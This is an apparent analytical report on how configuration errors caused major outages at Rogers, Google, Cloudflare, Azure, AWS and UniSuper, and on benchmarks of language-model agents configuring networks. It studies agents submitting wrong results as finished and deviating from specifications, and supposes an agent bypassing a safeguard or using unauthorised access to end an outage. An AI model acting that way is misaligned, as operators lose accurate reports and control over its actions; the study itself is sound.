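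The failed check was a risk score. Rogers first rated the upgrade "High" risk, but its algorithm lowered the rating because earlier phases had succeeded, and by the sixth phase it was "Low". Staff therefore did not have to test that phase's deletion in a laboratory or get senior approval. The first five phases were poor evidence that the sixth was safe, because it changed something different. Any scheme that relaxes the checks on an AI agent after a run of harmless changes would have the same flaw.

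The network Rogers used to manage its routers ran over the core that had crashed. Employees relied on Rogers phones, so almost five hours into the outage, the company had to send competitors' SIM cards to its sites. Staff had also made several other changes that night, which led them to suspect the wrong routers at first. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

### Fast data and fragile software

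Google's engineers found the cause of their 12 June 2025 outage in ten minutes, but the outage still disrupted services around the world for hours. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints in full, centres on Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit.

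On 29 May Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of quota check. It rolled the code out region by region, but the code ran only when a matching policy was present, and there wasn't one yet. The rollout therefore did not test the part that later failed. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region Service Control tried to read a value that wasn't there and crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

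Google says it lacked code to handle such errors and a feature flag, a switch that would have let it enable the new check gradually, starting with its own projects. It did have an emergency off switch, which it finished applying within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database, because they weren't programmed to wait a random interval before retrying. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's public status page had also failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice, and some had lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

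The length of the outage depends on when one considers it over. Google's preliminary report, as quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gave three hours, while BTW Media reported more than seven. Some products took longer to recover than Service Control itself, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with an improvement to database security (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was changing permissions so that each query would run under the account of the user who made it, with that user's limits. As part of this change, at 11:05 UTC, engineers let users see the descriptions of some underlying tables they could already use indirectly.

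Every five minutes, an existing program queried this database for the columns of a certain table and used the result to build a file for the system that distinguishes human visitors from bots. The query named the table but not the database it belonged to. This had caused no problems while only one copy of the table was visible, but now the underlying copy appeared as well, so the list contained duplicates. Cloudflare's network distributed the enlarged file to all its machines, as it did with every new version, because bots change their behaviour quickly. The software that handled web traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features, the traits the system uses to recognise bots, and it stopped with an error when the list exceeded that limit.

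The feature counts in Cloudflare's account don't match. Cloudflare writes that it normally used about 60 features and that the file doubled in size, which would make about 120, but also that the bad file had more than 200.

The fault was harder to diagnose because Cloudflare was applying the permissions machine by machine. When the query ran on a machine with the new permissions, it produced a bad file. When it ran on one without them, it produced a good file and the whole network recovered, sometimes for only five minutes. Internal errors seldom behave like that, so the engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time, although it ran on another company's equipment. Errors began between 11:20 and 11:30, and the engineers stopped the production of bad files at 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered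 at 17:06. During part of the outage, many customers could not log in to change their Cloudflare settings because the login page depended on a service that had failed.

At the time of the outage, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and both received the bad file. The new version returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away many real people. Software that keeps running with a bad setting may therefore do damage that is harder to notice.

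Microsoft's outage of 29 October 2025 suggests that gradual deployment is not enough. It affected Azure Front Door, which carries web traffic to many of Microsoft's customers and some of its own products. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), three Microsoft managers, explain that customers' changes passed through several stages, with a health check at each, and reached every site within five to ten minutes. That day, a sequence of changes handled by two versions of Microsoft's management software produced data that the servers could not process safely.

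The servers loaded the data and passed every health check, but crashed later during a background task that cleared away old configurations. By then the data had spread worldwide and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies, because the rollout appeared to have succeeded. On each server the crash took down the process that controlled all the others, and reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about four and a half hours. The outage ran from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC, according to Help Desk Geek.

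Three weeks earlier, on 9 October, the same protection system had caught similar bad data. Engineers then bypassed the system during a manual clean-up, and the data disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa. After the second outage, Microsoft slowed the rollout of customers' changes to about 45 minutes. It intends to speed up the rollout again once it has other safeguards, because customers expect changes to take effect quickly.

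Cloudflare failed again on 5 December while protecting its customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. It was raising the limit on how much of each web request its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025), engineers were introducing this change gradually when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a different system, which sent the instruction to every machine within seconds.

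On the older traffic software, the instruction triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for seven years. After skipping the disabled rule, the software still tried to use the rule's "execute" action, which no longer existed, and returned errors instead of web pages, Converge Digest reported. The fault affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. It lasted only about 25 minutes because the engineers could quickly reverse the change they had just made. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that both the firewall change and the off switch were meant to improve safety. Cloudflare's list of remedies after the November outage had included more global off switches.

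### What kind of error triggered each outage

Sorting the triggers into the four kinds of failure takes some guesswork, because companies usually publish what happened but not the ticket or instruction behind it.

| Outage | Closest category | Why one might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Route leak, 2019 | Specification error: the optimiser split routes as designed, but nothing required them to stay inside DQE | If DQE had meant to block them and left out the filter, it was a configuration error |
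| Facebook, 2021 | False belief about what the command would do | A mistyped command would be a configuration error |
| Rogers, 2022 | False belief that the filter was safe to delete | If the ticket asked for the deletion, it was also a specification error |
| Google, June 2025 | Configuration error: blank fields that nobody intended | A program should not crash on a blank field, so the bug may matter more |
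| Azure, 29 October 2025 | Configuration error by Microsoft's own software | Microsoft first blamed an "inadvertent" change to a customer's configuration |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | False belief, in an old query, about which tables it would see | The permissions change lacked a requirement to keep existing queries working |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | False belief that turning off the tool could not affect customers | The setting did what staff wanted, and a software bug did the rest |

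Facebook's entry is the least certain. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, the company declined to add anything to its blog post, and the exact command remains unknown. Azure's entry is uncertain because Microsoft changed its explanation. The table's last column uses an early review quoted by InfoQ (2025), which reads as though the cause was human error by a customer or an employee. By December, Tiwari and colleagues were attributing the bad data to defects in Microsoft's software.

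False beliefs triggered four of the seven outages, which fits the older routing data, and the only likely specification error is the one at DQE. The outages were picked for their size, so they can't show how common each kind of error is. None of the triggers was clearly overreach. The closest case was the clean-up on 9 October, when engineers bypassed a safeguard to finish a job. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that they lacked the authority, but an agent that did the same after an instruction to "clear the stuck data" would immediately raise the question of whether it had that authority.

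Specification errors are easier to find among the conditions that let the triggers do so much harm. Facebook's DNS servers followed their rule, but the rule did not allow for every site losing contact at once. The Rogers algorithm also worked as written, but it did not capture what makes a change risky. Azure's health checks tested whether servers were healthy at the time of the check, but Microsoft needed them to stay healthy afterwards. People had written these rules long before the outages, and an agent working under them would have inherited the same gaps.

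An agent might have prevented some of the triggers. A blank field is easy to find, and Cloudflare's code contained the query that the new permissions would disrupt, so an agent told to search for such queries could have found it. The December bug would have been much harder to foresee, because the instruction was valid and nobody knew that the software mishandled it. Perfect instructions from customers might not have prevented the Azure outage, because Microsoft's software produced the bad data from their changes. At Google, Azure and Cloudflare, the faulty code had done no harm until an unusual setting or sequence of changes triggered it. If agents make many more changes than people did, they could trigger more of these hidden faults, even when every change is correct.

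## What conventional automation did to configuration errors

Long before language models could configure systems, operators used conventional automation, which consists of scripts and control programs that follow fixed rules. Like an agent, such a program takes a request, works out which settings have to change and makes the changes, often on many machines at once. This automation is the nearest precedent for agents, and several large providers have described its failures in detail.

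On one reading of that precedent, automation removes typing errors but moves the faults into the software that translates requests into settings, and into the default values it uses when a request leaves something out. Five outages between 2024 and 2026 provide a test of this reading, because the providers explained both what people had asked for and what the software did.

### A routing rule that lost its restriction

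On 22 January 2026 Cloudflare wanted its Miami routers to stop announcing the addresses of a data centre in Bogotá. It had sent some of Bogotá's traffic through Miami, but upgrades had made the detour unnecessary. To make the change, the company's automation deleted one line from each of nine routing policies, the rules that determine which routes a router announces to which neighbours (Herdes and Strickx, 2026, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*).

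They published the deletion and the resulting rule for one neighbour, the provider Telia, so the original rule can be reconstructed. Without the labels that it also attached to routes, it looked like this:

```
from {
    prefix-list 6-BOG04-SITE-LOCAL;
    route-type internal;
}
then accept;
```

After the change, it looked like this:

```
from route-type internal;
then accept;
```

The original rule accepted a route only if its address was on Bogotá's list and the route was internal. The automation removed the list, so the rule then accepted any internal route. On Cloudflare's Juniper routers, "internal" includes any route that one Cloudflare router has learned from another, even if the route came from a different company.

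If *B* is the set of Bogotá's routes and *N* is the set of internal routes, the rule originally accepted *B* ∩ *N*, the routes in both sets. Removing Bogotá's routes from *B* leaves it empty, so the rule should then have accepted nothing. But the automation deleted the whole address condition. A rule without one accepts every address, so this rule accepted every route in *N*.

The Miami router therefore announced to its neighbours every route that Cloudflare carried across its backbone for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. It passed routes from Meta, a peer, to Lumen, a provider, which is a route leak. Other companies' traffic then flowed into Miami and congested the link to Atlanta. Cloudflare's filters, which accept only traffic for its own services and customers, discarded about 12 gigabits per second of other traffic at the peak.

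The leak lasted 25 minutes. The automation had run on only one router. An operator reversed the change by hand, then paused the automation so it could not apply the bad policy again.

As far as Cloudflare's account shows, the request was correct, and nobody asked for Miami to announce Meta's routes. The settings did not do what the request asked, so this was a configuration error, and software made it while translating the request. A reviewer could easily have missed it, because the deleted line named Bogotá, the request was about Bogotá, and the problem was visible only in the lines that remained. Herdes and Strickx write that the change "looks innocent at a glance" and that the incident was very similar to a 2020 Cloudflare outage. A person editing the policies by hand could well have deleted the same line.

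### An empty value that selected everything

Cloudflare's next outage came four weeks later, from a project to make its network more reliable. Some customers bring their own blocks of addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the internet for them. When a customer wanted to remove a block from the service, Cloudflare's staff did it manually. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, write that such manual steps are risky because they are so close to the live network. Engineers therefore wrote a task to regularly check the address database for blocks awaiting deletion and delete them.

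The task sent this query:

`/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`

The database server returned the blocks awaiting deletion only if `pending_delete` had a value. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, infers that the server expected something like this:

`/v1/prefixes?pending_delete=true`

Because the value was empty, the server skipped that part of its code and returned every block in the service. The task began deleting them, along with the records that linked each block to Cloudflare's products.

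Between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC the task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer blocks, and their owners' services became unreachable. It worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it with three-quarters of the blocks still in place. At the same pace it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. Some customers restored their own blocks through Cloudflare's website. About 300 blocks had also lost their product records, and Cloudflare had to send settings to every machine in its network to restore them. Cloudflare puts the total duration at 6 hours and 7 minutes, although its timeline, which ends at 23:03, covers an hour less.

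The faulty code had passed review and had been in Cloudflare's code base for two weeks before its release. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a block, but not what would happen if a task changed customers' data by itself. The data in their test environment was also not realistic enough to expose the problem.

The human requests were again correct. Some customers had asked to remove blocks, and the engineers wanted to delete only those blocks. Most of the customers who lost service had presumably asked for nothing. The fault came from a false belief about how the server handled the flag. The query contained a restriction, but in a form that the server ignored. Hochstein at first took it for a familiar accident, in which a database command has no restriction and so applies to every record. Anyone who read the query without the server's code would probably have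 approved it.

### A repair that grew to cover a whole datacenter

On 23 July 2026 Microsoft began repairing one fibre-optic device because it posed a risk to the network in the West US region of its Azure cloud. The repair cut the region off from the rest of the internet for nearly five hours.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, '26* (2026) discusses Microsoft's final review, which located the defect in a "blast radius analysis system". Blast radius is the share of users, machines or networks that one faulty change can affect. A tool with that name would normally help to limit this share, but this one expanded the repair to include every optical device that carried traffic out of one datacenter.

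Microsoft's preliminary review had put the defect in a different place. Petri's *Microsoft*, a news report on that review, quotes the company as blaming a bug in its "request conversion system". *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) explains that this system turns maintenance requests into machine-readable instructions. The two reviews may be describing overlapping software. The final review is the better guide to the cause because Microsoft had longer to investigate before writing it. In both reviews, a request about one device became an instruction about many.

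A safety check should have stopped the instruction. Its purpose was to enforce an invariant, a condition that every change must preserve: at least one of the two redundant paths out of the datacenter had to stay up. The check ran and approved the change, because it tested each device separately. Suppose that device A carries one path and device B the other:

| Devices removed | Path that remains | Safe? |
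|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes |
| B | A | Yes |
| A and B | None | No |

The check covered the first two rows but not the third. Let *D* be the set of devices in the request, and let Up(*X*) mean that at least one path remains after the devices in *X* are removed. The check tested Up({*d*}) for each device *d* in *D*, but the invariant required Up(*D*). With one device in the request, the two tests are identical, so the check would have worked on ordinary repairs. Microsoft had not designed it for a request that covered a whole datacenter.

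The automation withdrew the routes from all the devices at 14:44 UTC. Services that ran entirely inside the region kept working, but traffic could not enter or leave it. Microsoft declared full recovery at 19:41. Barua found acknowledged disruptions at 19 services run by other companies, and 16 of those services still had open incidents after 19:41.

The request to repair one device and the invariant were both correct. The errors were in the programs that were supposed to implement them. The check also relied on requests being small, which they had been until another program made one large.

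### A blank field and a race between programs

The Australian pension fund UniSuper lost its online services for nine days in May 2024, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. UniSuper and Google first attributed the loss to an "inadvertent misconfiguration" in a joint statement (UniSuper, 2024). Google Cloud later published the details in *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024).

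In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper and left one field blank. The tool filled in a fixed term of one year, a default that was unknown at the time. When the year ended, Google's systems deleted the private cloud. Google warns customers before deletions they have requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it got no warning. Google had replaced the tool with a fully automated process in late 2023, but UniSuper's private cloud still had the expiry date the old tool had set. UniSuper recovered with the help of backups that the deletion had not affected.

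This request is harder to judge than those in the three cases above. If the form that the staff filled in was the specification, it was incomplete, and a specification error led to the deletion. But UniSuper had asked for a private cloud, and nothing suggests that it wanted one that would be deleted after a year. By that standard, the expiry date was a configuration error, based on a false belief that the field could safely be left blank. Google says that its staff followed the company's control protocols, so the protocols evidently didn't require them to fill in the field.

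Nobody made a request at all in the outage that began at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to two automated processes in a race, meaning that the result depended on which finished first. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services rely. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that one can carry on if another fails. The failure happened in four steps:

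1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, began to apply it, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was out of date.
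4. The second Enactor ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come back into force.

DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any servers. The deletion had also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so engineers had to repair them manually. They restored the address records in a little over two and a half hours, but knock-on failures in other services continued into the following afternoon. The closest category for this error is a false belief about the system, because the delayed Enactor's plan would have been safe to apply if the other plans had not changed since its check.

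### Whether the faults moved

Four of the five outages involved a human request, and none of those requests was clearly wrong, yet automation still produced the wrong settings. No outage started with a mistyped value, though the field that Google's staff left blank comes close. On this evidence, conventional automation made configuration errors of its own rather than turning configuration errors into specification errors.

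Whether those errors moved from people to software, or were additional, depends on what would have happened if people had done the same work by hand:

| Outage | Where the fault arose | Would manual work have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, January 2026 | Translation of the request into router policy | Perhaps not, since a person might have deleted the same line |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Query with an empty value | Probably, because staff removed blocks only when customers asked |
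| Azure, July 2026 | Expansion of the repair's scope, then the safety check | Probably, because an engineer would have isolated one device |
| UniSuper, 2024 | Default for a blank field | Partly manual already: a person left the field blank and the tool supplied the date |
| AWS, October 2025 | Timing of two programs | Yes, but nobody could maintain that many records by hand |

The January leak is the best candidate for an error that automation moved. The February and July outages look more like errors that automation added, because nobody using the manual process could easily have deleted every customer's addresses or isolated a whole datacenter by accident.

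The part of the claim about defaults holds up well. In three of the five cases, the software treated a missing value as an instruction. It accepted all addresses when a rule had no address list, selected all blocks when a flag had no value, and added an end date when a form had none. The blank policy fields that crashed Google's Service Control in June 2025 had a similar effect. Software has to do something when a value is missing, and a programmer determines what, deliberately or not, long before the request arrives. A colleague who received a form with no end date would probably have assumed there wasn't one, or asked.

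The AWS outage fits neither part of the claim, since it involved no request and no missing value. Two incidents at Microsoft show other kinds of error. The February entries in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describe a policy that disabled anonymous access to Microsoft's own storage accounts unless they needed it. The policy was sound, but because of out-of-date data, automation applied it to accounts that did need anonymous access, from which virtual machines download software as they start. As a result, customers in several regions could not create or expand virtual machines.

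The September entries in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describe a failure closer to a specification error. Microsoft had temporarily stopped updates to a group of network gateways. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short period and overwhelmed a control service that an earlier change had already slowed. The restriction ended as planned, but apparently nobody had specified that the updates should resume gradually.

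The other half of the claim, that automation removes typing errors, is plausible but poorly measured. In Jim Gray's figures for Tandem computers, the share of failures attributed to operators fell and the share attributed to software rose, as expected, but these are only shares and do not isolate the effect of automation. None of the providers in these five cases published its error rate before and after it automated a task.

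The argument from scale is stronger. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of address records for services like DynamoDB and has to update them frequently as machines fail or new ones arrive. If a careful person updated 200,000 records and got one in a thousand wrong, 200 records would be wrong. A program that copies values from a database doesn't make such slips. Preventing them would matter, because slips caused more than half of the disruptive new-route incidents in the 2002 routing study.

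Companies don't publish reports on outages that automation prevented, so incident reports are poor evidence of this benefit. The five cases show how automation fails, but not whether it fails more or less often than people do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument about what automation leaves behind is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argues that automating an industrial process may "expand rather than eliminate" problems with the human operator. Designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this attitude, both quoted in Inner Airmanship's article for pilots, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018). First, designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. Second, a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator every task that the designer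 could not work out how to automate, often with little support.

The tasks that automation leaves to people tend to be the hard ones. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's warning that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. The people who supervise the automation also need to be skilled. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. *ACME*, a set of USENIX conference slides, applies the same reasoning to computer operations. According to one slide, automation turns some operator errors into design errors, which are harder to detect and fix, and deprives operators of the hands-on experience they need for troubleshooting.

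Designers' errors contributed to all five outages. The work left to engineers was hardest at AWS. After they repaired DynamoDB's address, the system that manages AWS's physical servers fell so far behind that it stopped making progress. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines. Later that morning they turned off an automatic safety mechanism because it was taking healthy equipment out of service.

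At Azure, the automation also made the fault harder to find. The physical links still looked healthy after the routes had disappeared, and the symptoms resembled a problem with outside networks. Surfing Complexity's best guess is that the repair did not appear in the log of recent events because the preparations for it had failed. Engineers did not begin to reverse the change for three hours. An automatic rollback system had detected the failed devices and repeatedly tried to restore them, but it needed the connection that the outage had cut.

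The response to Cloudflare's January leak went better. The team began investigating 15 minutes after the change, and an operator reversed it 10 minutes later. Only one router had changed, the unwanted announcements were visible from outside, and the operator could still reach the router. People seem to take over from automation much more easily when they can connect the symptom to a recent change. None of the reports shows whether engineers had lost skills through lack of practice, another of Bainbridge's concerns. The situation at AWS was apparently new, so the engineers there had no established procedure to forget.

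Bainbridge's argument can hold even if automation greatly reduces routine errors. Suppose a team's manual changes cause ten five-minute outages a year, and automation replaces them with one five-hour outage. Failures fall by 90%, but downtime rises from 50 minutes to 300, so an operator who counts incidents and a customer who counts lost hours would judge the automation differently.

The providers have mostly responded to these failures with more automation, including limits on how quickly automated systems can withdraw addresses. AWS did turn off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, but only until it could fix the race condition. This suggests that the companies still consider automation worthwhile, although at their size they have no realistic manual alternative.

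### What carries over to language models

An agent would inherit many of these faults because it would use the same tools. If an operator had asked an agent to repair one optical device and the agent had passed the request to Microsoft's maintenance system, the same defect could have expanded the request and the same check could have approved it. An agent would also need people who could take over from it, and keeping them prepared would be just as difficult.

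The problem of missing values carries over too, and could get worse. A form has a fixed number of fields, so a programmer can list the ones that someone might leave blank, but there is no such list for a sentence in ordinary language. For example, "Stop announcing Bogotá from Miami" doesn't specify which routers to change, when to change them, or what to do with a rule that becomes empty. A reviewer can read a script's code to find out how it handles such gaps, whereas a language model may fill them differently depending on how the operator words the request.

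Ordinary scripts and language models differ most in how consistently they repeat errors. Given the same input and conditions, a script makes the same error every time, which is why Cloudflare's automation damaged nine policies in the same way. This also makes the fault easy to reproduce, and correcting the script removes it. Programs that run side by side are an exception, as the Enactors' race depended on rare timing. A language model can handle a request correctly many times and then get it wrong. If it fails on 1% of attempts, independently each time, the chance that 100 tests reveal no failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. By contrast, a single test of the February query against realistic data would have exposed the bug. The main difficulty in testing a script is thinking of the right test, while a model also needs that test to be run many times.

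If a model edited nine policies separately, its edits could vary, and it might get only one wrong. That would limit the damage, but the error would be harder to spot among eight correct policies. Copies of the same model may also share a misunderstanding, in which case all nine would be wrong, as they were with the script.

The best reason to expect agents to do better than scripts is that an agent can ask what someone meant. Cloudflare's clean-up task received a list of every customer block in the service, supposedly all awaiting deletion. Most people would have stopped there, but the task had no rule about implausible lists, so it started deleting. A language model can compare the list with the purpose of the job and ask whether every customer is really leaving. A similar check would have helped at Azure, where a repair to one device turned into work on a whole datacenter. These outages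 don't show how often a model would ask, and the clean-up task ran on a schedule, so there might have been nobody to ask.

A script also cannot improvise. When Azure's rollback failed, the software kept retrying a method that could not work. An agent might have found another way to reach the devices and ended the outage sooner, or it might have used access that nobody had authorised. Azure's automation did act on devices outside the original request, but this was not overreach, because it was only following a faulty list. If an agent isolated the same devices, the network's logs could look identical. Investigators would need a record of the agent's instructions and intermediate steps to tell whether it had received a bad list or gone beyond its task.

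## How reliably AI agents configure systems

The argument that agents remove configuration errors depends more on whether a language model can check its settings than on how accurately it writes them. A simple script sends its commands and stops. An agent that has mistyped an address in a firewall rule can test whether guests can still reach the payroll server, find that they can, and correct the rule before anyone else notices. If agents do this reliably, they can make many mistakes in the first draft and still produce correct settings.

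Researchers have mostly tested AI agents that configure systems in emulated networks and disposable cloud systems, where a bad change harms nobody. They normally write a clear goal for each task, so most failures are configuration errors, meaning the agent didn't achieve the goal it was given.

### The working loop

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents control of emulated networks, in which ordinary computers run real router software. An agent receives a description of the network and a goal in plain language, and takes one action per turn for at most 20 turns. It can read the routers' current settings, apply commands, run a diagnostic test, wait for the routers to exchange updates, or submit the result. It sees the routers' output after each action. After the run, hidden tests check how the network behaves.

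One successful run involved four routers. Core had links to Aria and Brick, and both of those had links to Eason, so traffic could travel around the square in either direction. The routers used RIP, an old protocol in which a router prefers the path with the fewest hops and treats a distance of 16 as unreachable. Traffic for one block of addresses behind Core had to arrive over the link from Brick. Eason had to lose access to another block, which Aria and Brick could still reach. Partway through, the agent had applied these two commands to Core:

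```
offset-list P1 out 5 Ethernet0/0
offset-list P3 out 16 Ethernet0/0
```

The P1 line adds five hops when Core announces the first block to Aria, so that Aria prefers the longer route through Eason and Brick. The P3 line was meant to hide the other block from Eason. Core accepted both lines, but it keeps only one list of this kind for each interface and direction, so P3 replaced P1 without warning. P3 also cut off Aria instead of Eason. The agent found out only when it checked the other routers' routes. It then reread Core's settings, restored P1, moved P3 to Eason and submitted on turn 19.

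In the same run, the routers rejected two commands because the agent had entered them in the wrong place. The agent corrected each one on the next turn. Errors like these are the easiest to remove because the router reports them immediately.

### Why an accepted command can be wrong

A router accepts a command if it can interpret it and store the result. Whether traffic then goes where the operator wanted depends on the other commands, the other routers and the timing. Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026), in *NetAgentBench*, give an example from OSPF, a protocol that routers within one organisation use to share a map of their network:

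```
passive-interface default
no passive-interface eth0
```

The first of these lines stops the router from looking for neighbours on any interface, and the second makes an exception for eth0. They work on a new router. But if an agent applies them again to a working router, the router briefly stops looking for neighbours on eth0 between the two lines, and the neighbouring router may drop the connection. The settings are the same before and after, so comparing the files would not reveal the problem.

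Comparing text is misleading in other ways too. Liu and colleagues scored how closely each agent's changes matched a reference solution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weakest agent scored 0.51 but completed only 4.6% of its tasks, because a network with half its settings right seldom works. The strongest scored 0.80 and completed 85.2%, so some of its working solutions must have differed from the reference.

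### Strong and weak models

Liu and colleagues built the tasks from vendor manuals, tutorials and lab exercises. A language model drafted each task, human reviewers checked that the goal was unambiguous, and scripts ran a reference solution to confirm that the tests worked. This produced 96 templates, ranging from simple fixed routes to private networks that run across a provider's backbone. Each template had five versions with different names and addresses, which made 480 tasks. Four models attempted every task with and without "thinking" (reasoning at length before acting), for 3,840 runs.

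| Model | Thinking | Tasks passed | Actions rejected | Submitted a wrong result | Reached the turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 4.6% | 45.5% | 12.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 9.4% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 23.3% | 9.0% | 37.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 42.1% | 13.9% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 65.6% | 2.7% | 14.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 79.4% | 3.8% | 7.9% | 24.6% |
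| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 85.2% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | On | 73.8% | 1.9% | 9.8% | 13.1% |

V4 Pro without thinking failed about 71 of the 480 tasks. It submitted a wrong result in only about 16 of these and ran out of turns in the other 55. The difference matters to an operator because someone can take over an unfinished change, but nobody may recheck one the agent has reported as done. Even so, a half-finished change can disrupt a live network. The turn limit was fairly tight, as the 19-turn RIP run suggests. In another 58 or so runs, V4 Pro reached the limit with a network that already passed every test.

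The Qwen3 models are small enough for a company to run on its own machines, but they were much less reliable at judging their own work. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B submitted wrong results slightly more often than right ones, so its report that a job was finished was weak evidence that the job had been done correctly.

From the failed runs, Liu and colleagues identified four patterns. They did not count how often each occurred, but some of their other measurements give a rough idea:

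| Pattern | Example | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | An agent combined routes in RIP with a workaround from other protocols instead of RIP's own command | Rejected actions, from 45.5% for the weakest agent to about 2% for V4 Pro |
| Unproductive hesitation | An agent kept checking its BGP connections and never finished setting them up | Immediate repeats of the same action, from 49.6% for the weakest agent to 0.1% for the strongest |
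| Giving up early | After one malformed action, an agent submitted an untouched network | 7.9% of V4 Pro's runs and 1.3% of Qwen3-32B's with thinking on, and none elsewhere |
| Deviating from the specification | An agent replaced the link addresses in the task with its own scheme | None |

The last pattern is a configuration error, despite its name. The task stated the right addresses, and the agent configured others.

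The two Qwen3 models account for about 77% of the roughly 2,000 failed runs, so the failure patterns may describe weak models better than strong ones. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Giving up early is an exception, because it mainly affected V4 Pro. With thinking on, that model sometimes issued several actions in one turn, received an error message, and immediately submitted. These runs could explain about two-thirds of the drop in its pass rate.

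Agents were also inconsistent across versions of the same task. The five versions of each template differed only in details such as names and addresses, but differences between versions accounted for 57% of the variation in scores in the median setting. An operator who saw an agent make a change correctly at one site would therefore have limited reason to trust it with the same change at another.

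### What the agent knows about the network

An agent that starts with wrong information about a system can get a change wrong before it writes any commands. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025) measured how much a good description of the network's current state helps. They tested an agent built on GPT-4o on a small three-stage Clos network, a common data-centre layout in which every leaf switch connects to every spine switch. Operators from a large networking company wrote requests in their own words, and the agent attempted 13 of them three times each. It wrote settings in YANG, a format that works across equipment from different manufacturers, and human experts judged the results.

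Without a verifier, a program that checks the format, only 33.33% of the outputs had valid syntax. The verifier sent its error messages back to the agent, which corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds. In the end 76.92% of the configurations were fit to deploy, which matches 30 of the 39 attempts. (The syntax figures don't quite fit together, since a third of 39 leaves 26 errors and 87.5% of 26 is not a whole number.)

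The agent got these results when it first turned the relevant settings into a description in ordinary language. When it worked from the raw configuration files, accuracy fell to 46.15%, or 18 successful attempts. With no information about the network's state, every attempt failed, even with the verifier. The sample is small, and models newer than GPT-4o may handle raw files better. But the request and the model stayed the same throughout the comparison, which suggests that some errors that look like poor configuration skill happen because the agent doesn't understand the network.

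*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) describes a simpler case from a large, live demonstration network, where a chatbot assisted the staff. Someone asked the chatbot for basic commands for a Cisco 8000 series router. It assumed that the router ran the IOS XE operating system, but this series runs IOS XR, whose commands have a different structure. An agent that first read the software version from the router would have avoided the error.

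### Repairing systems that have failed

An agent has to work out what is wrong before it can repair an outage. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) created 90 failures in running systems built on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and connects programs across many machines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best overall with the Sonnet 4.6 model, both diagnosing and repairing 60.7% of the failures, or 53.7% when the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, which was sometimes one of these disturbances.

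The same agent scored 60.8% on problems from older benchmarks but only 28.2% on new kinds of failure, such as faulty hardware or several faults that reinforce each other. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. Claude Code and Stratus, a specialised repair agent, attributed the errors to the application in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk.

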